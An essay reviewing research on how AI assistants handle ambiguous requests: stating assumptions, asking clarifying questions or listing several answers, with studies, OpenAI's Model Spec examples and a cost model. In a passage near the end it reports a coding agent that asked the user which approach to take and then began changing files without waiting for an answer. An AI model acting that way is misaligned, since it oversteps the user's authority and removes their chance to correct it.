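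Users don't seem to prefer an answer just because it appears faster, either. Compar:IA sometimes showed a stored answer all at once instead of generating a new one that appeared gradually. Chen and colleagues compared 265 texts that visitors had seen both ways. The texts won 57 percent of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29 percent when they appeared at once.

Evidence on whether people like longer answers is easy to misread. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from the same French site. After allowing for formatting, vocabulary and which model wrote the answer, they found that an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had 8.3 percent higher odds of winning, which raises the chance from 50 to about 52 percent if the two are otherwise equal. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that a longer answer may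 win because it is more complete. Length also tends to come with bold text and lists, so their effects are hard to separate. People may also prefer longer answers that are no better where it matters. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), which compares answers to clinical cases, reports that the preferred answers were systematically longer but not safer.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, came closer to isolating the effect of empty words. They had a model rewrite answers to exaggerate one of five features, such as length or jargon, while trying to keep the rest the same. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Across the five features, people on average slightly disliked the exaggerated versions (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a reward model, which scores answers during training, favoured them (+0.36). Reward models and AI judges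 preferred the wordier version about 60 percent of the time.

The French votes and these experiments are compatible if people like longer answers when the length adds content and mildly dislike padding. A statement of interpretation is padding if it only restates the question, but it ought to count as content if it names a real choice. Neither study included a statement of that second kind, and a user who sees no ambiguity may take it for padding anyway.

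AI systems that rate answers can't yet settle whether assumptions are worth stating. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave AI judges pairs of answers in which one contained added filler. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured the padded answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the other. Reward models vary too. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether they could pick the correct answer to school mathematics problems when it was either shorter or longer than a wrong one. An older model did so 84 percent of the time when the correct answer was verbose and about half the time when it was concise. Four newer models all did better when it was concise, one of them by 81 to 56 percent. A developer who relied on such systems to decide whether to state assumptions might get opposite results from different models, and would learn little about users from either.

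Longer answers are not reliably harder to follow, either. In the finance conversations studied in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), length by itself was not consistently linked to users' difficulty, and among answers written in difficult prose, the longer ones had less predicted misunderstanding. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an assistant related its answers to the user's circumstances, which added 21 words, more than twice the length of the Georgia statement. Across about 400 participants, answer length didn't predict how persuasive the answers were. Persuasiveness is only one outcome, but the result gives no sign that a couple of dozen extra words have much effect on their own.

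Stating the interpretation takes up valuable space. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, used webcams to track the gaze of paid online workers as they read AI answers. The early part of an answer got the most attention, and some people barely read the answer. Webcam tracking is imprecise. The workers also had to rate what they read, so ordinary users may read even less. An opening statement therefore fills the most-read part of the answer with something that, on this view, most users don't need. Moving it to the end frees that space, but fewer people will see it.

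*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) found something similar in a small study. Eleven people compared two AI systems, one of which wrote long answers and sometimes put its clarifying questions in the middle or at the end. People tended to scan these answers and didn't always notice the questions, yet when asked about length, they said they valued the longer answers. In a long answer, readers may miss a statement of the assumed interpretation, and that may be a bigger problem than any harm the statement does to the answer.

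### What happens to trust

The other claimed drawback is that an assistant that keeps stating its assumptions will sound unsure, so users will rely on it less. The most relevant experiments are about doubts over facts, so their results may not apply to assumptions about what the user meant.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. A control group saw answers from an AI search engine without hedges. In two other groups, a random half of the answers opened with a hedge, either personal ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but..."). A fourth group had no AI. Four of the AI's answers were right and four were wrong.

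| Measure | No hedges | Personal hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Wish to use the AI (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

Personal hedges made people agree with the AI less, have less confidence in its answers and want to use it less, but hardly changed how trustworthy they thought it was. People who saw these hedges also got more questions right. Impersonal hedges had no statistically significant effect on any of these measures compared with the control group.

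The drop in people's wish to use the assistant is bad for whoever sells it. The users still benefited overall from the hedges, because the AI was wrong half the time and they had been agreeing with it too much. Making people doubt an assistant that is nearly always right would help less. When the AI was right, people in the group that saw personal hedges answered correctly 92.2 percent of the time if it didn't hedge and 89.2 percent if it did. With impersonal hedges the fall was larger, from 94.8 to 83.1 percent. People also spent longer on a question when the hedge was impersonal, 2.23 minutes against 1.84, and the difference of about 23 seconds is far more than the time needed to read the hedge.

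All of this concerns doubt about the facts. A stated interpretation, such as "taking this as the median in the US state", expresses no such doubt. It might not affect trust in the figure, but Kim and colleagues didn't test this kind of statement.

The wording of the statement probably matters. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4 percent of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68 percent with "I would answer it's" and 96 percent with "I am certain it's". If "I'm not sure which Georgia you mean, but" sounds like the first of these, users may discard a good figure. "For the US state" gives the interpretation without expressing doubt.

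Extra words can also make people too confident in an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated how likely AI answers were to be right. For 179 of them, the researchers varied both the hedge and the length of the explanation. The shortest answers had a median of 9 words, short explanations 24 to 34 and long ones 64 to 115. People grew more confident with each increase in length, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.57 with the shortest answers and 0.54 with the long explanations.

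The short explanation was only 15 to 25 words longer than the barest answer, so small additions can matter. Those extra words gave reasons to believe the answer, which a stated interpretation does not do, but it might still make an answer look more careful than it is.

The experiment closest to this question varied whether the assistant asked clarifying questions. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or a flat. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of the three recommendations each person received broke a requirement written on the screen beside the chat.

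People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but their general trust in the assistant was unchanged. They spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing the recommendation, compared with 81 in the other group. They also accepted 52 percent of the faulty recommendations without changes, compared with 39 percent in the other group. They accepted 60 percent of faults in the part of the decision that a question had covered and 43 percent of faults elsewhere.

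This is some evidence against the fear that users lose trust when an assistant draws attention to what they meant. Users may instead trust the answer too much. A user who reads "in the US state" and sees that it is right could relax and miss that the figure is ten years old. But Zheng and colleagues' participants had answered questions and received recommendations fitted to their replies, and a nine-word statement may not have a similar effect. None of these experiments compared answers that state their interpretation with otherwise identical answers that don't, which is the comparison needed to measure any loss of trust.

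### Whether repeated statements stop being read

Even if one statement takes little time to read, users who see hundreds of them may learn to skip the opening words of an answer. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of a browser extension that warns people about risks in chatbot responses, cites earlier research in which users paid less attention to security warnings, and obeyed them less, as the warnings were repeated. It recommends cutting redundant warnings, but adds that only longer trials could show whether users keep paying attention to the useful ones.

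There is little direct evidence about AI disclaimers. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short passages of advice with a disclaimer at the top, at the end or nowhere, and asked how much the disclaimer had influenced them. Placement made no significant difference. Todkar suggests that people have learned to ignore such notices, but the survey didn't follow anyone over time. The measure is also odd, because people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost the same as those who saw one at the top (3.26).

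People seem to notice a disclosure that appears once. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 79 percent of the people who saw a disclosure of the chatbot's persuasive intent before a conversation remembered it afterwards. Some of them may have guessed, since 30 percent of a group that saw no label reported seeing one that said they were talking to an AI.

These findings apply only partly to stated interpretations. A disclaimer like "This may be inaccurate" never changes, so a user who has read it once can skip it without losing anything. A stated interpretation changes with the request and tells the user something about this particular answer. But if every response opens with "Taking this as" and the interpretation is nearly always what the user meant, users can reasonably get into the habit of skipping that too.

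### Stating the reading only sometimes

An assistant could state its interpretation only when it is unsure. Suppose it reads 95 out of 100 requests correctly. If it always states its interpretation, users see 19 statements that confirm what they meant for every one that exposes a misreading. If it does so only when it has about a 30 percent chance of being wrong, they see a little over two confirmations for every misreading. Statements would then be rare enough to add almost nothing to the length of the average answer, and worth reading when they appeared.

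Steyvers and colleagues found support for this approach on factual questions. When they selected only the ratings in which the strength of the hedge happened to match the model's confidence, people were better at judging whether the answers were accurate. Hedging about what the user meant could help in the same way, but only if the model can detect when it is unsure of the meaning.

Users who have learned that an assistant states its interpretation only when a question is ambiguous will assume that a question answered without a statement had one meaning. If the assistant has missed a second meaning, they are less likely to suspect a misreading than users whose assistant never states its interpretation.

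## The case for asking first or answering several readings

By the time an assistant states its interpretation, it has usually acted on it. A wrong guess about a salary figure is quickly corrected, but people who want the assistant to ask first are mostly thinking of longer tasks. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that spends 30 actions building a table for a quarterly report before it realizes that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters.

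That agent can rebuild the table, but an agent that has emailed the wrong customers can't take the emails back. Stating its assumption clearly only tells the user what went wrong.

### How fast a correction loses its value

Gulati and colleagues measured how much a correction helps when it comes late. They took 84 tasks from *LHAW*, each with a detail missing, and supplied that detail in a message from the user partway through the run. The message arrived after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the actions the agent normally needed with full instructions. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

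The strongest result came from short tasks in which agents used online tools. Agents solved 80 percent of the tasks with full instructions, but only 40 percent when the goal was left out and never supplied. Learning the goal 10 percent of the way through raised the success rate to 78 percent. Learning it 30 percent of the way through raised the rate to only 50 percent, and at 70 percent it made no difference. Details about which data to use lost their value more slowly.

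According to the abstract, agents corrected after the midpoint do even worse than agents never corrected. The detailed results support this only in some cases. On a set of software repairs, agents that learned the goal at the 90 percent mark still solved 71 percent of the tasks, compared with 46 percent for those that never learned it. The abstract's claim also rests on just 18 combinations of model and task.

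A user who finds a wrong assumption in a finished report can correct it only after the agent has done all the work. Having the agent start again takes more time and money, but the user may still get the result they wanted. An agent can also state its interpretation before it begins, so that a user who is watching can stop it. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, includes a user who asked for a change to a project's introductory notes and saw the agent start running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. A user who was away would not have seen the mistake until the software was installed.

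### Choosing which requests to ask about

An assistant that asked about every request would be tedious to use, so it needs a way to decide when to ask. *Clarify When Necessary*, by Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi, divides the process into three stages: deciding whether to ask or answer directly, asking a clarifying question if one is needed, and answering in light of the reply. For example, if a user asks "Who won the US Open?", a system that answers directly might say Novak Djokovic. If it first asks which event the user means and the user replies "women's singles", it can say Coco Gauff.

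Zhang and Choi wanted to test only the first stage, so they gave GPT-3.5 the possible readings and had it write both the clarifying questions and the users' replies. That way, a system couldn't fail by asking a bad question.

Their own method for the first stage, IntentSim, estimates how uncertain the model is about what the user wants:

1. The model writes one clarifying question about the request.
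2. It then plays the user and answers that question ten times, with some randomness.
3. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing.
4. The method calculates the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of answers in each group.

Entropy is zero if all the simulated users want the same thing and rises as they disagree more. In one example, a user asks for the number of Whitney Houston's Grammy Awards. 80 percent of the simulated users meant awards she won and 20 percent meant nominations, for an entropy of 0.72. An even split would give 1. The system asks about the requests with the highest entropy.

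IntentSim samples what users might mean rather than possible answers, but the same model simulates the users, so they may all share its default reading. It also measures disagreement only over the one question the model generates, so a question about the place would not show whether users meant the mean or the median.

Zhang and Choi tested IntentSim on answering factual questions, translating ambiguous English sentences into French, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Asking usually helped. Clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy in choosing between two translations from 50 to 86 percent, but two smaller Llama 2 models got worse.

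The factual questions also give some evidence on whether one reading dominates. When every reading counted equally, GPT-3 answered 23 percent correctly without asking and 41 percent after asking. When the readings were weighted by human annotators' original answers, the figures were 52 and 62 percent. GPT-3's default guess was right much more often for the readings annotators had chosen, and asking helped less. However, the annotators were not the people who typed the questions.

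IntentSim beat three other methods in four of the six combinations of task and model, but none of the methods was good at choosing which requests to ask about. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, IntentSim scored between 0.50 and 0.63 at identifying the requests that a clarifying question would help. If a system may ask about only 10 percent of requests, choosing them at random captures 10 percent of the possible gain, while IntentSim captured between 6 and 24 percent. The 2023 version of *Clarify When Necessary* reported double the gain of random selection, but in the final version only one of the six combinations reached that level.

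IntentSim didn't help a stronger model either. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with simulated users who each had one reading in mind. On factual questions, the model made an average of 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation with no guidance on ambiguity and 0.86 with IntentSim. Telling it to ask whenever it detected ambiguity cut the average to 0.28, but conversations grew from 1.9 to 4.2 turns, and the model kept returning to points it had already raised or the user had already settled. Asking worked better when the task was to draw a chart from a table, which has a limited number of columns to ask about. Wrong assumptions fell from 1.16 to 0.73, conversations lengthened only from 1.8 to 2.3 turns, and the model rarely repeated itself.

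The accuracy of GPT-5.4's final answers changed little from one approach to another, but this is weaker evidence for guessing than it seems, because the simulated users noticed and corrected every wrong assumption. A bad guess added a turn but never left anyone with a false belief. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also assumes such corrections in one of its tests, where the agent is told that the user will correct an off-topic answer, so it can commit to an answer sooner. If real users don't notice misreadings, tests of this kind understate the value of asking.

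### Coding agents with incomplete instructions

People who want the assistant to ask first worry about long jobs, and software repair is closer to those. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten 500 real problem reports from software projects so that each still described the problem but left out details needed to fix it. Agents worked from the full report, the short version alone, or the short version with an instruction to question a simulated user who had the full report.

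All six models fixed more problems when they asked than when they had only the short version of the report, by up to 74 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, reaching 89 percent of the score it got with the full report. Two older Claude models reached about 80 percent of theirs, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 percent. Asking didn't save work, though. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 75 steps when it asked and 65 when it didn't.

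The comparison is biased toward asking because agents that didn't ask received no correction at all. An agent that stated its assumptions and let the user reply might have gained much of the same benefit. The shortened reports also tended to have fewer code snippets and error messages than vague reports by real people, so the agents had more to ask about.

In a second experiment, agents received either a full or a shortened report and could choose whether to ask. The instructions either mentioned questions neutrally or strongly encouraged them.

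| Model | Didn't ask when details were missing (neutral / encouraged) | Asked when the report was complete (neutral / encouraged) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 18% | 8% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 10% | 0% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% / 66% | 0% / 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% / 94% | 30% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 6% | 46% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both counts with encouragement. Llama asked about almost everything, Deepseek asked less when told to ask more, and Qwen never asked. These models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may be better at choosing when to ask, but a policy of asking first is still limited by that judgment.

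The models also differed in how many questions they asked and what they asked about. When they had to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 asked the user about four questions and Qwen asked about six, but they got nearly the same amount of information. The Claude Sonnet models read the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Deepseek asked about implementation details that the person reporting a problem often wouldn't know.

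### Giving several answers

*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) proposes giving every plausible answer, each paired with a version of the question that has only that answer. The aim is to avoid both guessing and "prolonging the user's information-seeking session with clarification questions". If a user asked when the first Harry Potter film came out, a system would reply that it premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in cinemas on 16 November.

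The people who built the dataset often discovered a second reading only after searching several Wikipedia pages. Someone who asks how many episodes there are in the second season of *The Seven Deadly Sins*, a Japanese animated series, probably doesn't know that the answer is 25 without a bonus episode and 26 with it. An assistant that asks before searching won't know this either. Giving both numbers takes one line and tells users about a distinction they had no reason to expect.

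Researchers then disagreed about how to handle ambiguous questions. Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov (2023), in *Answering Ambiguous Questions with a Database of Questions, Answers, and Revisions*, worked on a version of the task that calls for one long answer summarizing the answers to all the readings. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) proposed a return to clarifying questions and supplied one for each of 5,653 ambiguous questions. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* argues that long combined answers are wordy and often don't state which reading each part assumes. It trains models to list short answers instead, each under an explicit interpretation. *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025), a benchmark of harder questions, also calls for a separate set of answers for each plausible reading, such as when a user asks who directed *King Kong*, which several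 directors have filmed.

Listing an answer for every reading gets long quickly, because each independent two-way choice doubles the number of readings. Three choices make eight readings, and a fourth makes sixteen. At a dozen words each, eight answers take about 100 words and sixteen take almost 200. Asking takes only one question per choice, so three questions are enough to tell all eight readings apart.

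Factual questions usually stay below that. In the test portion of Min and colleagues' dataset, 24 percent of questions had two answers, 16 percent had three and 16 percent had four or more, so two or three lines would be enough for about seven in ten of the ambiguous questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* uses data with more readings per ambiguous question, about 4.3. An assistant can also shorten the list by assuming the less important details and saying so, as with the year in the Georgia question.

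Dutta and colleagues would count each answer in such a list as a separate guess, so a list of four would contain three wrong guesses. This seems harsh for a list of salaries, because a reader can skip the lines about other countries in a second or two. But it's fair for longer work, since most readers wouldn't want eight versions of a market report, and for actions, since an agent shouldn't book flights on several dates in the hope that one is right.

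### The burden of questions

The main objection to asking is that it makes people work. How much they mind seems to depend on whether the questions help them. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), people looking for a product were willing to answer 11 to 21 questions on average, and most found the system helpful. Some gave up because they were tired or the questions were irrelevant. These people had a specific product to find and a system that could do little except ask, so the numbers are a poor guide to how many questions someone who wants a salary figure would answer.

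In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, an assistant asked two questions before recommending a purchase or a plan. Only 17 percent of the people who answered them agreed that the questions took extra effort. The questions also saved some work later, as people asked for changes to suit their preferences after 11 percent of recommendations, compared with 19 percent when the assistant hadn't asked. The researchers had picked the questions carefully and given each one two ready-made answers, which is easier for users than an open question such as "Could you provide more detail?"

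A harder problem is that users may not know the answer to a clarifying question, or may get it wrong. In the product study, 12 to 17 percent of people's answers contradicted the description of the item they were looking for. If 15 percent of answers were wrong and the errors were independent, a user asked three questions would get all three right only 61 percent of the time. Someone who doesn't know the difference between a mean and a median can't usefully say which they want. Showing both figures would help more, because the user could see how far apart they are before deciding whether the difference matters.

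Choosing questions more carefully can remove some of the burden. *CONTRA* (2026), a method for coding agents, keeps only the questions whose answers would change what the program does. With a limit of five questions per task, it identified the necessary ones better than three earlier methods on all four models tested. An assistant can use much the same test to choose which assumptions to state.

A clarifying question also doesn't have to interrupt the user. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) points out that a search engine can show a question beside its results, so people who don't need it can skip it. A voice-only system may not have that option, but a chat assistant can answer under the most likely reading and then ask whether the user meant the other one. This is very close to stating the assumed interpretation, but phrased as a question.

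### Asking while the work continues

For longer jobs, an agent can send its question at once and do work that doesn't depend on the reply while it waits. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) analysed this in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, using a mathematical model of an agent that lacks one piece of information. At each step, the agent can search old records for that information or do other work. It can also submit a question to a person who is only sometimes available, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

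Wang and colleagues show that it can be better for an agent with other work to do to ask sooner, because it can work while it waits. In one of their examples, an agent with nothing else to do should search first, and it ends up needing the person half the time. If it has one more piece of work to do, it should ask immediately, and the person answers 75 percent of the time. Letting the agent withdraw its question reduced the total cost in the example by only about 1 percent, from 3.60 to 3.55, and again raised the chance that the person had to answer from 50 to 75 percent. The agent loses less time under this design, but the person may have to answer more questions.

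The model assumes that the agent knows which work is independent of the answer. *SWE-Clar* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this in practice. It had two models build software for a simulated client, either asking all their questions before writing any code or asking as they went. For one model, 30 of 100 tasks succeeded only when the questions came first, and seven succeeded only when it could keep asking. For the other, the numbers were 29 and three. The paper suggests that new information kept changing decisions the agent had already made. This counts against writing code that the answer might overturn, but not against gathering records or reading files while a question is open.

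An agent that asks a question also has to let the user answer it. *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents, lets an agent retrieve past records while it waits for confirmation, but not take any action that needs consent. A user of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents, reported in *Agent bypassed a question screen and began modifying files* that the agent had asked which approach to take while the user was called away to the phone. About ten minutes later, with the question still on the screen, it was changing files, apparently following its own recommendation. In another thread, *Cursor Agent keeps skipping questions in plan mode*, a user who runs several sessions at once objected that an agent should never follow its own recommendation without confirmation. The company treated the behaviour as a bug. If an agent asks and then guesses anyway, the user may believe that nothing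 will happen until they reply, and so have less reason to check than if it had never asked.

### When each beats a stated guess

Asking first is better than a stated guess when a misreading would be hard to fix and the user is there to answer. Suppose an agent reads a request correctly nine times out of ten and the job takes an hour. Guessing wastes six minutes on average, while a simple question to someone at their desk may take 15 seconds. If the user has left for the night, waiting for a reply could take twelve hours, so the agent should first do the work that doesn't depend on the answer, then proceed on a stated guess if the user can undo the result. If nobody can undo it, the agent should wait. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) gives robots one tool that asks and waits, for example before the robot touches something personal, and another that notifies the user and carries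 on.

Giving several answers is better than giving a stated guess when there are perhaps two to four readings, each answer fits on a line, and the answers differ enough to matter. It is especially useful for people who didn't know their question had more than one reading, as with the question about trading volume. The user also doesn't have to spot a wrong guess, because the right answer is already on the page, though they still have to read the labels.

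Assistants would then state a guess only when one reading is much more likely than the others and a mistake is easy to correct, or when there are too many small choices to ask about or list.

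## Deciding case by case: developers' rules and the costs to weigh

In its Model Spec, a public document describing how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI tells them to choose between guessing and asking in much this way. In the first version, from May 2024, the heading of the relevant rule mentioned only asking: "Ask clarifying questions when necessary". By February 2025, stating assumptions came first. The AI commentator Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, gives that version's heading as "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) lengthened it to "Consider uncertainty, state assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate".

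### What OpenAI's rule requires

Under the October 2025 rule, a model should first try to fill gaps from the conversation, the user's files or the web. If it is still unsure, it can ask, state or confirm its assumptions, make an informed guess, or tell the user what information would improve the answer, in any combination. It should usually attempt the task unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the request is too unclear. OpenAI adds that trivial questions waste the user's time, and that making an assumption the user can correct may work better.

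The rule is a "guideline", the lowest of the Spec's five levels of authority for instructions, so context can override it even if no one mentions the rule. A developer who requires the model to return only code has already limited where it can state an assumption.

During 2025, OpenAI also narrowed what models may assume. In the February version, OpenAI (2025) told them to "make reasonable assumptions" about people's implicit goals, and barred them from pursuing goals that the instructions didn't state or imply. By October, OpenAI told them merely to consider plausible goals, and had replaced "imply" with "logically dictate". Between the two versions, it had added principles for agents that act in the world, according to its *Model Release Notes*. That probably explains the stricter wording, since misunderstanding what someone wants does more harm once the model can send email.

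OpenAI revised the Spec again in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a new structure built around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), a model facing an ambiguous question should cover all the possibilities if it can, and otherwise ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative. The examples below come from the October 2025 version and may not match the current wording.

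Models may not follow these rules. In OpenAI's own tests, compliance with the Spec rose from 72 percent for GPT-4o to 87 percent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those scores cover many kinds of behavior, from safety to tone, so they don't measure how often a model states its assumptions when it should.

### Four examples and one principle

| Request | Response OpenAI wants | Response OpenAI rejects |
|---|---|---|
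| Popular colleges in Rochester | Answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may have meant another Rochester | Ask whether the user means New York or Minnesota |
| The roster of the Giants | Ask which of three teams, or answer for San Francisco if the assistant remembers that the user is a fan | Answer for San Francisco without any such clue |
| Help with a Valentine's card for a husband | Ask about the tone and any special memories | Write a generic card |
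| Translate Python code into JavaScript and output only code | Write the code, with a comment naming the environment it assumes | Ask which environment will run the code |

"Rochester" and "Giants" can each refer to more than one thing, yet OpenAI wants the assistant to guess which Rochester a user means and to ask which Giants. The likely reason is that a guess about Rochester is more likely to be right. Rochester, New York, has two well-known universities, while Rochester, Minnesota, is famous mainly for a hospital, so someone asking about colleges probably means New York. The baseball Giants and the football Giants both have millions of fans, so a guess between them could easily be wrong.

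OpenAI rejects the Giants answer with the comment "Guessing without any context", even though the answer names the San Francisco team and so lets the user see which reading the assistant chose. In its view, stating a guess doesn't excuse it when it is little better than chance. The example's title also allows a "comprehensive answer", but that would mean listing about 80 players for the two American teams alone.

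The request for a Valentine's card has only one meaning, but it lacks material that only the user has, such as a shared memory. Stating an interpretation can't supply that material. OpenAI wants the assistant to ask because a generic card "would not really advance the conversation". This is harder to reconcile with its general advice to attempt the task first. Someone who can't decide between romantic and funny might find a short draft more useful than a question about tone, because people often recognize the wrong tone when they see it.

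In the code example, the output may go straight to a program, so the assistant can safely state its assumption in a comment but can't safely ask a question, which there may be nobody to answer. Node.js is also a good guess, since the Python code opens a file by its path, which Node.js can do and a web page ordinarily can't.

OpenAI gives two further examples of when an assistant shouldn't guess. If a user shows it a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, the assistant should ask for the name of the medicine and not suggest that it looks like ibuprofen. If a user wants to know what to ask their nurse before a procedure, the assistant should write "your nurse" and avoid "her". That wording doesn't depend on the nurse's sex, so the assistant doesn't need to state an assumption or ask a question.

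All six examples fit OpenAI's stated principle of weighing the harm from a wrong assumption against the user's time and the delay. OpenAI attaches no numbers to this principle, so two people can accept it and still disagree about the Giants example. Mowshowitz thinks many of the new examples in the 2026 version have such obvious answers that they don't teach a model how to handle hard cases. The Rochester and Giants examples are more useful because the two requests look alike but call for different responses.

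### Between the literal words and the guessed intention

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Giving only one word to someone who asks for a word that means happy would be too literal, because they may want several to choose from. If someone wants an essay to flow better, rewriting the content would be too liberal, because they probably don't want the argument changed. The constitution also says Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

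Users usually notice when an answer is too literal, such as a single word, and can ask for more. They may miss an overly liberal edit, because they may not compare every paragraph of a smoother essay with the original. An assistant therefore has more reason to mention changes that went beyond the request than to explain why it followed the request closely.

OpenAI warns against the same two errors in a passage of the October 2026 Spec that Mowshowitz quotes. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases the user didn't foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgment with its own. An assistant that tells the user when it departs from their literal words is still making a judgment, but not privately, so the user can reverse it.

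The same revision adds a subsection on how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of people's intentions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). By Mowshowitz's account, the model should use such information silently or naturally where possible, without overgeneralizing from it. Memory makes a misreading less likely, but a San Francisco Giants fan may still ask for the Giants roster and mean the football team. If the answer names the team, the user can see the mistake. If the remembered detail affects something less visible, such as the currency or tax year, the user may not realize that the assistant relied on it.

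OpenAI has given developers of agents different advice. Its *GPT-5 Prompting Guide* (2025) includes sample instructions for agents that should keep working without supervision. These tell the agent to pick the most reasonable assumption, proceed, and document it for the user afterwards instead of asking for confirmation, on the grounds that it can always adjust later. For ambiguous questions, the *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* (2025) suggests either asking one to three precise questions or offering two to three interpretations with labelled assumptions.

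The two guides are consistent if the first is for work the agent can redo and the second is for questions from someone who is present. On that reading, a developer who copies the first guide's instructions into an agent that sends invoices is applying them to work the agent can't redo.

### Putting the costs in minutes

A simple calculation shows when each policy is cheapest. It needs seven quantities:

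- p is the chance that the assistant has misread the request.
- L is the loss if the user never notices the misreading.
- c is the cost of repair if the user does notice.
- d₀ is the detection rate without a statement, and d₁ is the rate with one.
- r is the cost of reading the statement.
- q is the cost of a question that settles the matter.

If the assistant answers silently, the user loses nothing when the reading is right. When it is wrong, the user notices with probability d₀ and pays c, or fails to notice and pays L. Stating the reading replaces d₀ with d₁ but makes every user pay r. The expected costs are:

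Silence = p[d₀c + (1 − d₀)L]

Stating = r + p[d₁c + (1 − d₁)L]

Asking = q

Subtracting the second from the first gives p(d₁ − d₀)(L − c) − r, so stating beats silence when

r < p(d₁ − d₀)(L − c).

The right-hand side is the chance of a misreading, times the extra share of misreadings that users catch, times what they save by catching one. If any of these is close to zero, the statement isn't worth reading.

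In an invented example, an unnoticed misreading wastes 10 minutes, repairing a noticed one takes 2, and reading a statement of the assumed interpretation takes 0.1 (six seconds). Users notice half of misreadings without a statement and 80 percent with one. If the assistant misreads one request in five, answering without a statement loses an average of 0.2 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10) = 1.2 minutes per request. Including one reduces the average to 0.1 + 0.2 × (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10) = 0.82 minutes, so asking the user a clarifying question is the fastest option only if it takes less than 0.82 minutes.

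The next table uses the same figures but varies the chance of a misreading. A question is assumed to take half a minute to read and answer.

| Chance of a misreading | Silence | Stating | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 1.20 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

Answering without stating an interpretation has the lowest expected loss when the chance of a misreading is below about 4 percent. By the same measure, stating the interpretation is best from there to about 11 percent, and asking the user what they meant is best above that. People who favour different policies may disagree only because they have different requests in mind.

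Stating the assumed interpretation is the best policy over a narrower range than its supporters might expect, and sometimes it is never the best. If a question takes only 15 seconds, asking and stating both begin to save time over silence when the chance of a misreading is about 4 percent, and stating is never the fastest policy. With these figures, stating is fastest in some range only if a question takes more than two and a half times as long as the statement. This is a good argument for short statements. Nine words take a little over two seconds to read, so a question would have to take under about six seconds for a statement of that length never to be the fastest choice. Few people can read a question, type a reply and wait for the answer that fast.

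The detection rates matter most and are the hardest to guess. If the assistant misreads one request in five and the statement raises detection from 50 to only 55 percent, it would save an average of 0.2 × 0.05 × 8 = 0.08 minutes per request. Reading it takes 0.1 minutes, so omitting it would be better even at that high error rate.

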